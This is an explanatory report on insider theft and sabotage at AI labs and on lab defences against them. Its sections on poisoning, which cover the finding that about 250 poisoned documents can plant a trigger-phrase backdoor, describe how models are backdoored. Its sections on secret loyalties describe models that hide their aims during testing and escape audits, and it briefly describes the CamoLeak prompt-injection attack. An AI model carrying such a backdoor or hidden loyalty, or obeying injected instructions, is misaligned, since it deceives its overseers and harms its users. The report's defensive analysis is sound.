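| Ghandali, Ghandali and Khosravi, Google and others | Files on processor security and cryptography | Messaging platform, personal devices and photographs | Unclear | Google's security systems detected one defendant's activity | Indicted in February 2026 |

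Once the companies had a suspect, they found they already held a lot of useful evidence. Google had footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge, but had no reason to look for it until it heard about his presentation. The productivity tool had logged Alfozan's questions from 17 August, more than six weeks before anyone found the recorder. Those questions would have been hard to pick out in advance from thousands of ordinary ones about meeting rooms.

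The suspects also made mistakes, or allegedly did. Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems at a conference. According to the complaint, Alfozan returned to a room where OpenAI had just found a recorder, and left another in an unattended bag. More careful people are less likely to be caught, and so less likely to appear in the table.

The detection times are misleading for a similar reason. As an invented example, suppose several employees start stealing files at the same time, and their company has a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing each theft. On average, the company will take 20 months to notice a theft. After two years it will have noticed about 71 per cent of the thefts, and those will have taken only about 10 months to notice on average. Anyone who studied only the known cases would think the company detected theft about twice as fast as it really did.

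The table also leaves out thefts that companies discovered but never made public. The complaint against Alfozan did not name OpenAI, which chose to identify itself. In the Ghandali case, the Justice Department still refers to two of the employers as "Company 2" and "Company 3". A lab that discovered a theft might dismiss the employee quietly to avoid embarrassment, or because a trial could expose more of its secrets.

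Prosecutors' priorities also affect which cases become public. The three cases in the table have alleged connections with China, Saudi Arabia and Iran. The US government was looking for cases like these, and a task force set up to keep critical technology from hostile states coordinated the expanded charges against Ding. An engineer who took a training method to an American rival might face a civil suit or no case at all, so we can't tell from the table how often insiders steal for foreign governments rather than for themselves or a competitor.

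## Has anyone sabotaged an AI lab from the inside?

Prosecutors accused Ding of taking information from his employer and Alfozan of recording it, but accused neither man of damaging anything. Public cases of insiders damaging a company's AI work are much rarer. The clearest one at a large developer involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, in 2024. A Beijing court has also jailed an engineer for deleting another team's AI data, and xAI has twice blamed unauthorised changes for its chatbot's behaviour. Some of these cases may not be sabotage.

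### The intern at ByteDance

On 18 October 2024, messages in several groups on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, alleged that an intern had put destructive code into a big company's model training and that it had reached more than 8,000 chips. A Hong Kong report, am730's *TikTok母企字節跳動實習生向AI訓練模型「投毒」被炒 否認損失慘重*, quotes a message that put the possible loss above $10 million. Two English reports, ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* and Yicai's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, give the figure as "tens of millions".

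The next day, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The company said the interference affected a research project in its advertising technology team, but not its official projects, online services or large language models. It called the figures of 8,000 chips and $10 million seriously exaggerated, but didn't give its own. Two days later, the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, still presented the $10 million as fact.

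ByteDance gave more detail in an internal notice in November. It alleged that the intern, Tian Keyu, was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and that in June and July he wrote and altered code to attack the project's training. 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* repeats a report that the training results kept rising and falling and that ByteDance's engineers couldn't find out why. On GitHub, people claiming to be Tian's former colleagues also accused him of two months of attacks. Outsiders can't verify who they were, but the period matches the one in the notice.

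Tian denied it at first. He told a WeChat group that he had left after finishing a paper, and that someone else had altered the code and framed him. He also complained to the police about the rumours. According to an unnamed ByteDance employee, the company had initially left the matter to his university, and decided to sue because he kept denying it. ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) points out that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much. A week later, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. ByteDance's commercial technology department had published it with Peking University.

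The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, when Bloomberg reported on Tian's new start-up, which had raised nearly $30 million. Bloomberg had seen a ruling that ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). The payment was one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had wanted.

Tian has now admitted to much less than ByteDance alleged. In an interview, he said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He called this wrong and compared it to a vigilante act. It would have wasted some of the intern's time, but the intern would probably have noticed quickly. ByteDance alleged that Tian secretly altered shared code for two months, which could have spoiled the work of everybody who used it. The court's finding of breach of contract could fit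 either account, and the press reports don't explain which one the court accepted.

If a chip costs roughly $2 an hour to run, the 8,000 chips in the online claims would cost $16,000 an hour, and all their work would have had to be wasted for about 26 days for ByteDance to lose $10 million. The $1.1 million in the lawsuit would pay for about 380 chips running for 60 days, which is more plausible for a single research project. But the lawsuit isn't a neutral estimate either, because ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage in public and to emphasise it in court.

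### Deleted data in Beijing

In August 2026 China's top prosecutors publicised what they described as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, without naming the company. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) gives the details.

The engineer worked on AI-generated short dramas. In the summer of 2024, his company told his department three times to move its files to a new group of servers, after which staff would no longer be allowed to use the old ones. He acknowledged the instructions. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with a password that still worked and looked for his department's files. He found none, so he tried to list the files of the AI games department. When the system was slow to respond, he ordered it to delete everything in the directory and went home.

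Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then, 89 terabytes were gone, including training data the games department had collected over several years and files for its own 3D models. The department's research stopped while colleagues tried to recover the data. In March 2026 a court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He appealed and lost.

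He said in his defence that he thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors found messages showing he had agreed to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was making room for the acquaintance's model. In a later message, he said he would dare to do it again.

The deletion was deliberate, so it counts as sabotage in a broad sense. But prosecutors said he wanted the disk space, and nothing suggests he had anything against the games department. He received a far heavier penalty than Tian, who faced only a civil suit even though ByteDance accused him of intending harm.

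### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people who tag it on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions that it follows in every conversation. Editing the prompt changes a chatbot's behaviour almost immediately without altering the model's weights, and the company can reverse the edit just as fast.

In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction once users pointed it out, as Wiggers (2025) recalls in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation.

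The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa whatever they had asked, including when a baseball podcast's account wanted a player's statistics. This went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

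xAI reversed the change. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, which it soon did, and to add checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review. It didn't say who was responsible or what happened to them, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

If Babuschkin was right about the February change, it wasn't sabotage, because the employee was trying to improve Grok. The motive for the May change is unknown. Whoever made it may have wanted to embarrass xAI, or may have clumsily tried to make Grok promote a political view. Musk himself had made similar claims about South Africa, which led some people to doubt that a rogue employee was to blame. Outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised, and the company had an interest in blaming an individual.

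It can also be hard to tell which effects a known change caused. That same week, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people murdered in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) covered those answers, xAI had not said whether they were related to the edited prompt.

### Why sabotage is harder to recognise than a leak

When a newspaper prints a lab's secret, the lab knows the secret got out, even if it never finds the source. But the only sign of sabotage may be a model that performs slightly worse than its developers hoped. That also happens constantly without sabotage, because chips fail, data contains errors and programmers make mistakes.

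How quickly people notice sabotage depends on what it affects. X users saw Grok's strange replies within hours because Grok posted them in public. The Beijing company took 17 hours to notice that its files were disappearing. At ByteDance, the alleged interference lasted for weeks, and it showed up as erratic training results, which have many causes other than sabotage.

Small amounts of damage can be almost impossible to separate from chance. Suppose that a lab trains the same model many times, and that its test scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point (so about two-thirds of the scores fall within a point of the average). Someone then tampers with the training in a way that lowers the average by half a point. With the usual statistical standards, which allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real difference, the lab would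 need to compare about 63 normal runs with 63 affected ones:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 63

If the tampering lowered scores by two points, about four runs of each kind would be enough. But a lab may train its largest model only once because each run is expensive, and then it has nothing to compare the result with.

Even if engineers find the faulty line and learn who wrote it, they still have to judge the motive, as with an accidental exposure. This is hard because a competent programmer can disguise a harmful change as a mistake, and suspicious colleagues can misread an honest error. In the Beijing case, the deletion was consistent with the engineer's claim that he thought the data was useless, but his messages to the acquaintance undermined that claim.

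The public record probably omits the most careful saboteurs, like the most careful thieves. There may be few such saboteurs, though, because insiders have far more to gain from selling or publishing a secret than from quietly ruining an experiment. IT之家's *字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例* (2026) reports that ByteDance dismissed 114 employees in mainland China for serious misconduct in the second quarter of 2026 and referred eight of them to the authorities. The cases it describes involve leaks, improper copying and social media posts, and none involves damage to a model.

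### How few poisoned documents a model needs

An insider could also tamper with the data that a model learns from, which researchers call poisoning. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the model's input. Ordinary tests wouldn't include the phrase, so the model would seem normal.

Earlier research generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens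 (words or parts of words). The datasets included documents that trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest dataset was 43 times bigger than the smallest. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the largest dataset would have required nearly 11,000. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

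This matters most for outsiders, who can put text on the internet and hope that a lab collects it. An insider who can edit the training data could add 11,000 documents almost as easily as 250, so the smaller number would mainly help the insider avoid attention. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones would be about one in a million. A lab that looked only for large, unexplained changes in its data would miss them.

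Gibberish is also a simple effect that anyone who saw it would recognise as a fault. An insider with a serious purpose would want something subtler, such as a model that writes insecure code for one customer. The experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for that, or that the pattern holds in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. They also used research models that were poisoned deliberately, so they are evidence that a backdoor is possible, but not that an insider has put one in a commercial model.

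### Could an insider give a model a hidden loyalty?

In the most worrying version of this idea, a model secretly works for one person. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that someone inside an AI company could train this loyalty into its models. Such a model would serve its users normally until it had a chance to help that person gain power.

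The argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and widely used. If models do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them. The insider could therefore act years before any model was capable of helping with a coup. Government departments and armed forces might later use these successors without knowing that they were loyal to someone else.

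One objection is that a hidden loyalty would be very difficult to create. Souly and colleagues taught models to react to a fixed phrase, whereas a loyal model would have to recognise opportunities its creator never foresaw, hide its aims during testing, and keep them through later rounds of training. Developers can't yet reliably give models even the values they openly intend. Davidson and his co-authors expect this to get easier, because someone with access to highly capable AI could use it to design and conceal the loyalty.

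Another objection is that too many people could notice. A junior engineer who tampered with training would have to hide it from colleagues who build, test and monitor the same model. This objection is much weaker if the insider is the chief executive, who could choose the testers or restrict what they see. It is also weaker if AI systems have replaced most of those colleagues.

Even a successful insider would control only one company's models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a single hidden loyalty can't affect every system. They also want companies to audit their models for secret loyalties. Like any search for a backdoor, such an audit is difficult because the auditors don't know what would trigger the behaviour. A model with a secret loyalty could pass because the audit never triggered it.

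No insider is publicly known to have given a commercial model a secret loyalty. The February change to Grok's prompt favoured two powerful men, but it was written in plain English, and users found it by asking Grok for its instructions. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* gives a 10 per cent likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. That figure is a personal judgement, and it includes coups without secret loyalties, in which leaders use openly obedient AI or keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

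## How do labs guard against insiders, and how well does it work?

An insider who wants to steal or leak a secret has to join the lab, learn the secret and get it out. One who wants to sabotage a model has to be able to change it. Labs try to block each of these steps. The 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes in detail how they could do this. Most of the public evidence about what labs actually do concerns OpenAI.

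### What each measure interrupts

| Measure | Step it interrupts | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Joining the lab | Someone who turns against the lab later |
| Compartmentation | Learning a secret | Someone who needs the secret for their work |
| Access logs and alerts | Reading or copying unusual amounts | Theft that looks like ordinary work |
| Blocked outbound connections | Sending files out | Anything a person remembers |
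| Two-person approval | Taking or changing something alone | Two people acting together |
| Exit procedures | Using access after leaving | Use of copies taken earlier |

Vetting happens mostly before someone starts work. It can uncover a false CV or a hidden tie to a rival, but it can't show what an honest recruit will do three years later. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 and he began uploading its files in 2022, so even a thorough check at the start might have found nothing. Vetting also works poorly against a patient state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a capable adversary may train its own people to be strong candidates before they apply for sensitive jobs. Such a recruit may be an excellent engineer with a clean record.

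Compartmentation means limiting each project's information to a named list of people. The RAND study treats it as the main defence for methods, which a lab can't simply lock in one server as it can weights. In the loosest form, managers make a habit of sharing sensitive results only with colleagues who need them. A stricter lab keeps formal lists and blocks everyone else's access on its computers. The strictest labs also separate the systems themselves, so that even an administrator in one compartment can't open another's files. If a lab has 20 secret projects and each employee knows about only one, a bribed engineer exposes one project instead of all 20.

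Access logs give a lab a chance to notice what people read, but don't stop them from reading it. Software can learn what each person normally does and raise an alert when, for example, someone copies files from several compartments into one folder. It also raises false alarms. If a lab checks 3,000 people every week and the software wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them, the lab would get 15 false alarms a week, or 780 a year, when there may be only one thief or none. At two hours each, these would take up most of one investigator's time. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but also make it more likely to miss someone like Ding, whose copying Google didn't notice for more than 18 months.

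Making employees take holidays is a simpler way to notice something odd. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating duties, for labs that expect serious attempts by foreign intelligence agencies. While an employee who is hiding something is away, somebody else does the job and may find it.

Copying a file onto a computer doesn't get the file out of the lab if the computer can't reach the internet and staff can't plug in a memory stick. On computers that need a connection, software can inspect uploads and messages for confidential material. Neither measure stops a person from photographing the screen, as prosecutors allege happened in the Ghandali case.

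Two-person approval makes it harder for a malicious insider to act alone. A lab can require a second employee to be present when anyone opens its most sensitive material. It can also split a cryptographic key into shares so that, for instance, any three of five holders must cooperate to use it. Requiring approval for changes as well as copying helps prevent sabotage too. But the second person has to review each request carefully, and nobody should be able to skip the check. xAI said that whoever changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 had bypassed its review process.

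When someone leaves, the lab should cancel their accounts and badge, collect their devices, and have them confirm that they have returned or deleted any lab material in their personal accounts. It should take similar steps when someone changes roles. The engineer jailed in Beijing got into the old servers with a password that still worked, and Jasmine Wang says she kept her access to an executive's inbox after asking OpenAI to remove it.

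### How OpenAI "tented" Strawberry

Citing unnamed people close to the company, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI was developing projects under a system called "tenting". Other outlets' summaries all rely on that report, so they don't independently confirm it.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) explains that OpenAI admitted people to a project by "reading them in" and kept information about it from everyone else. The main example was Strawberry, the reasoning model that OpenAI released as o1. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, writes that only employees with clearance for Strawberry could discuss it in communal office space. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, people working on the model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Either rule would stop an engineer from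 discussing a problem with Strawberry in communal office space with a colleague who lacked access.

The rule about conversations is as important as the rule about files, because if staff can discuss a method freely, colleagues without access to the documents can still learn how it works.

OpenAI combined tenting with several physical and technical measures:

- **Fingerprint scans** controlled entry to some parts of the office. A colleague can scan someone else's badge, as happened with Ding's at Google, but it's much harder to borrow a fingerprint.
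- **Offline computers** held some of the company's most sensitive technology. Someone who broke into the ordinary network couldn't reach these machines through it.
- **A "deny-by-default" rule** kept internal systems off the internet unless someone approved a connection. Under the opposite rule, which blocks only known dangers, a lab has to think of every danger in advance.

According to The Decoder, the restrictions on internet access were meant to protect model weights. OpenAI also tightened its staff vetting, though the summaries don't include details.

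One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", which apparently meant that employees inside the tent could see the whole project and those outside could see none of it. An engineer who maintains the software that loads training data might need to know how much data Strawberry used, but not what was new about the model. OpenAI would have had to tell this engineer too much or too little. The same person said that OpenAI later became more flexible and told more people what they needed to know without telling them the rest.

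It's difficult to judge from Strawberry whether tenting worked. The project's name and purpose became public in July 2024, which looks like a failure, but the internal document may have got out before the rules were in place. Reuters had seen it by May, and McKay dates the start of OpenAI's security changes to that summer. The name spread further than the details of the method, which is what tenting is meant to achieve, but a source might have known those details and chosen not to describe them.

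Later evidence is less encouraging. In 2026, at least a year after OpenAI introduced tenting, The Information published the name Astra and then claims about how the model worked. If OpenAI had tented Astra, either someone on the list talked or the information got out some other way. If it hadn't, tenting didn't cover one of OpenAI's most important projects.

OpenAI reportedly sped up its changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting doesn't prevent this, because anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers without help from an insider. The new rules made more sense as a response to the general risk of espionage, and OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that no specific incident had prompted them.

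### The cost to research and safety review

Compartmentation stops colleagues on different projects from discussing their work, so it prevents some useful conversations. If a lab divides 1,000 researchers into 20 projects of 50, only 24,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of colleagues, or about 5 per cent, belong to the same project. Most of the other pairs would never have discussed their work anyway, but compartmentation could keep a team that is stuck from talking to somebody who solved the same problem last year.

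OpenAI staff noticed that tenting separated even senior people from one another and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Secrecy also makes recruitment harder, because many AI researchers come from universities, where they are used to discussing their work openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep some of that openness to attract these researchers.

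The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a lab's methods are valuable enough to justify the time it would lose in protecting them. The answer varies between projects, which is a good argument for using tents selectively.

Restricting access to information can also hinder safety work. A safety researcher who isn't cleared to know a model's architecture may see that the model's written reasoning has become harder to follow, but be unable to investigate the cause or even know whom to ask.

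Compartmentation can also protect a saboteur, because fewer colleagues can notice a secret loyalty or other tampering, especially if the saboteur decides who gets access to the project. A lab that worries about both leaks and sabotage therefore needs someone outside the project to inspect the work.

Giving safety reviewers access to every important project is probably the right solution, but it makes their accounts especially attractive to a thief, because one password gives access to several projects. It also makes the reviewers natural suspects, since an investigator who compares the lists for two leaked projects will find them on both, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The lab should consider why they were on the lists before it treats their names as evidence.

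### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights introduced a scale of five security levels. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a lab's defences could probably stop. The 2026 study applies the same scale to methods and adds measures specific to information that people can carry in their heads.

| Level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop | Approximate scale of the attack | Examples of measures against insiders, from the 2026 study |
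|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, alerts about unusual behaviour, spot checks |
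| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Two-person access, mandatory holidays, travel limits, checks on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Government-style clearance, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment |

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 3 also needs everything from levels 1 and 2. Insiders first appear by name at level 3. They have much less money and expertise than a criminal gang, but RAND grouped the two because robust protection against either takes a similar investment. The measures only partly overlap, so a lab could spend heavily on keeping hackers out, describe itself as close to level 3, and still be poorly protected against its own staff.

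The insiders at level 3 are people such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher acting alone. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is more dangerous, because the service can provide money, training and technical help. Even at level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such people to be hard to detect, so they rely on compartments to limit a planted employee to one part of a lab's secrets. At level 5 the lab also asks for something like a government security clearance, which they consider a more direct but still imperfect defence.

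Most AI researchers would be unused to working under the higher levels. At level 4 they would have to report certain relationships, get approval before publishing or posting about their work, and work remotely only from fixed places the lab had approved. Level 5 might involve living on site. It would also bar people from belonging to two top compartments, which would be particularly awkward because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Level 3 is more realistic for an ordinary company, and many defence contractors already work similarly.

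*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the top level into something that labs could build. It concentrates on things that a lab has to plan years in advance, such as buying hardware and constructing buildings, including shielded ones.

These levels are useful for comparing a lab's defences with the attackers it expects, but they rest on judgments about which attacks are feasible. RAND based the original scale on interviews with 32 experts, who it notes sometimes disagreed significantly. It lists only two of them as specialists in insider threats. The 2026 study consulted fewer people. Neither study reports a trial that measured how often attempted thefts succeeded at labs with different levels of security.

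A lab may also fall short of a level because of where it stores its weights. Level 2 of the 2024 report requires labs to store weights only on servers. According to *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, labs sometimes still kept weights on their researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expected this to become less common.

### What happened at OpenAI

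OpenAI is the best test of these ideas because outsiders have got into its systems and staff have described their complaints to reporters. In 2023 an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

That reply is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the hacker didn't get into any restricted channels. But it also means that every employee could read details of GPT-4, so any route into the company-wide channels was enough to get them. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent board members his memo about Chinese espionage after this incident.

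Reuters reported in November 2026 that the worries had started even earlier. Its story, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, relied mainly on five people familiar with the matter. They said some staff had raised concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. These employees thought controls were so weak that foreign governments could get sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some left the discussions thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

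The most specific complaint was about broad access to code and research documents. Staff could read about projects unrelated to their own work because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. A monorepo makes it easy for engineers to find and reuse other teams' code.

OpenAI could have had fingerprint scanners and a rule against discussing Strawberry in the kitchen and still left much of its code open to many people. Tenting covered only particular projects, and accidentally leaving a project's code in a shared store can undermine it. An engineer whom OpenAI kept out of the meetings might then have learned a good deal by reading the code.

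OpenAI disputed how serious this was. It said that much of its most sensitive work was stored separately under strict controls, and that the monorepo contained neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so some of the complaints may describe how OpenAI used to operate. But OpenAI did not say that all of its most sensitive work was stored separately, and a method it considers routine might be very helpful to a rival.

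Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools for their own work without anyone checking the changes. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. A careless change by a well-meaning employee can open a way in for an outsider, and vetting employees would not have prevented this.

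In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI and showed how one employee's account can expose a shared store of code. Deutscher (2026) describes the steps in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. The researchers first got into OpenAI's public forum through a flaw in its image-processing software. The software's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum was still running the old version. The researchers then found a mistake in the login system that OpenAI's employees used for both the forum and internal systems, and took over an employee's account, which gave them access to the company's internal code.

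Careful vetting of the employee, who had done nothing wrong, made no difference at that point. An outsider with a stolen account can do whatever its owner can, so giving staff broad access also gives it to anyone who impersonates them. According to NDTV, the systems that Hacktron reached included the monorepo. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", which appears to conflict with the company's assurance about what the monorepo leaves out, unless the sources and the company define secrets differently.

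OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. On 3 November OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint". The announcement, reproduced by Mediafax, raised the maximum reward for reporting an exceptional flaw to $172,000, compared with the $6,500 Hacktron had received. OpenAI also hired Cathedral, the start-up that had just disclosed its intrusion into Anthropic, to help.

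OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job", and that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. There is some evidence for this, since staff found the hidden recorder within about two days and OpenAI responded quickly to Hacktron. But in both cases OpenAI reacted after someone had already got in, or had allegedly made recordings for weeks. Its reassignment of so many engineers also suggests that it was not satisfied with its defences.

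Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition. He wrote on X that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This would explain why staff could warn about the same weakness for years without getting it fixed, since an engineer who is dividing up a code store isn't improving a model. His claim that labs can't make that trade is less convincing, because OpenAI found engineers for the work in August, when competition was no weaker.

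### AI agents and broad access

Before AI agents could search code for an intruder, a large, badly organised codebase provided a little protection. Someone with access to OpenAI's monorepo still had to find the valuable parts, and the code was dense and complicated enough that this may have deterred some intruders.

AI agents can search code much faster than a person can. If a store held 20 million lines of code, a person reading 2,000 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours to get through it, or about five years of full-time work. If each agent could read 200,000 lines an hour, 100 agents could finish in one hour. These figures are invented, and a person wouldn't read every line. But agents can read everything without being told where to look, then report which files seem to contain an unpublished training method.

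Faster searching weakens access logs as well as secrecy. A lab has months to notice a thief who must spend months opening unfamiliar files, but if the search takes an afternoon, an alert may arrive after the thief has finished. Unusual file access is also harder to define when honest engineers send agents through thousands of files every day.

An agent can also connect scattered information. The outsider in the invented Heron example had to come across three documents that shared a codename, but an employee with an internal search agent could ask it for every mention of Heron. The answer could be secret even if none of the documents were.

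Prosecutors have alleged something similar in a real case. According to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. An employee could have tried to find this out without AI by searching calendars and asking colleagues, but the colleagues might have wondered why he was asking.

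Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a further problem, which arises when a coding assistant has more access than the person using it. A lab might let the assistant read all the lab's code so that it can give better suggestions. An engineer who isn't allowed to open a restricted project could then receive a suggestion based on that project's code. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the access controls on the files are working.

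Outsiders may be able to exploit such assistants too. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack that extracted code and passwords from private projects through GitHub's Copilot Chat. It used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI model will read.

The straightforward remedy is to limit an assistant to the current user's permissions and to log what it reads for that user. The RAND study's level 4 would also forbid coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. Neither measure helps much if the user is already allowed to read nearly everything. Agents therefore strengthen the case for compartmentation, because a lab can no longer rely on the size of its archives to hide what is in them.

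### Why weights are easier to protect than names

The size of a leading model's weights makes them much easier for a lab to protect. They take up terabytes of storage, so the lab has a good chance of noticing if someone tries to steal them. Suppose the weights occupy two terabytes and the lab lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave the servers that hold them. Copying all of them out would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Smaller secrets are harder to protect this way. A page describing a training method might contain 3,000 characters, which would take about a quarter of a second to send over the same connection, and a person can memorize a codename and take it home without using a computer.

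Most employees who use a model don't need to see its weights. They can send it questions through software that returns only the answers, as customers do. But RAND points out that far more people need to know about a model's architecture, including the researchers who improve it and the engineers who make it run faster, and that the architecture could leave "in the mind of an engineer". Even more people need to know a project's codename.

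| Measure | Model weights | A short description of a method | A codename |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping files on guarded servers | Strong | Weak once people have learned the method | Very weak |
| Limiting outbound data | Strong | Weak | Almost none |
| Two-person approval for access | Strong | Some, until people have read it | Almost none |
| Alerts about unusual copying | Strong | Some | Almost none |
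| Compartmentation | Strong | Strong | Some, if few people need the name |
| Exit procedures | Strong | Weak | Almost none |

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and even "strong" doesn't mean certain. RAND counts at least one past case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

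The RAND researchers extended their work from the theft of model weights to the theft of methods. They kept 38 of the ways to steal weights that they had identified earlier and added six, including listening in on a room, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation and learning from former staff. A lab that had prepared only for the theft of files would have little defence against most of the new ones.

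Former employees are the hardest to guard against. A lab can cancel their accounts within minutes of their departure, but they still remember what they worked on. They may not realise that something they regard as general experience is one of the lab's secrets. A confidentiality agreement lets the lab object after a former employee has talked, which may deter them from passing on a valuable method. It is much less likely to stop them from mentioning a codename to a friend.

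## When may an insider tell an outsider, and through what channel?

Labs sometimes want outsiders to see confidential information, usually so that someone independent can check their safety claims. An employee who shares it within the lab's limits isn't leaking. The law also protects some reports that a lab never authorised, but mainly when they go to a public authority.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

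On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR sees more than the public does, and publishes its conclusions and what evidence it can.

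Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. An Anthropic employee can therefore discuss a failed safety test with METR, but not the architecture of the model tested.

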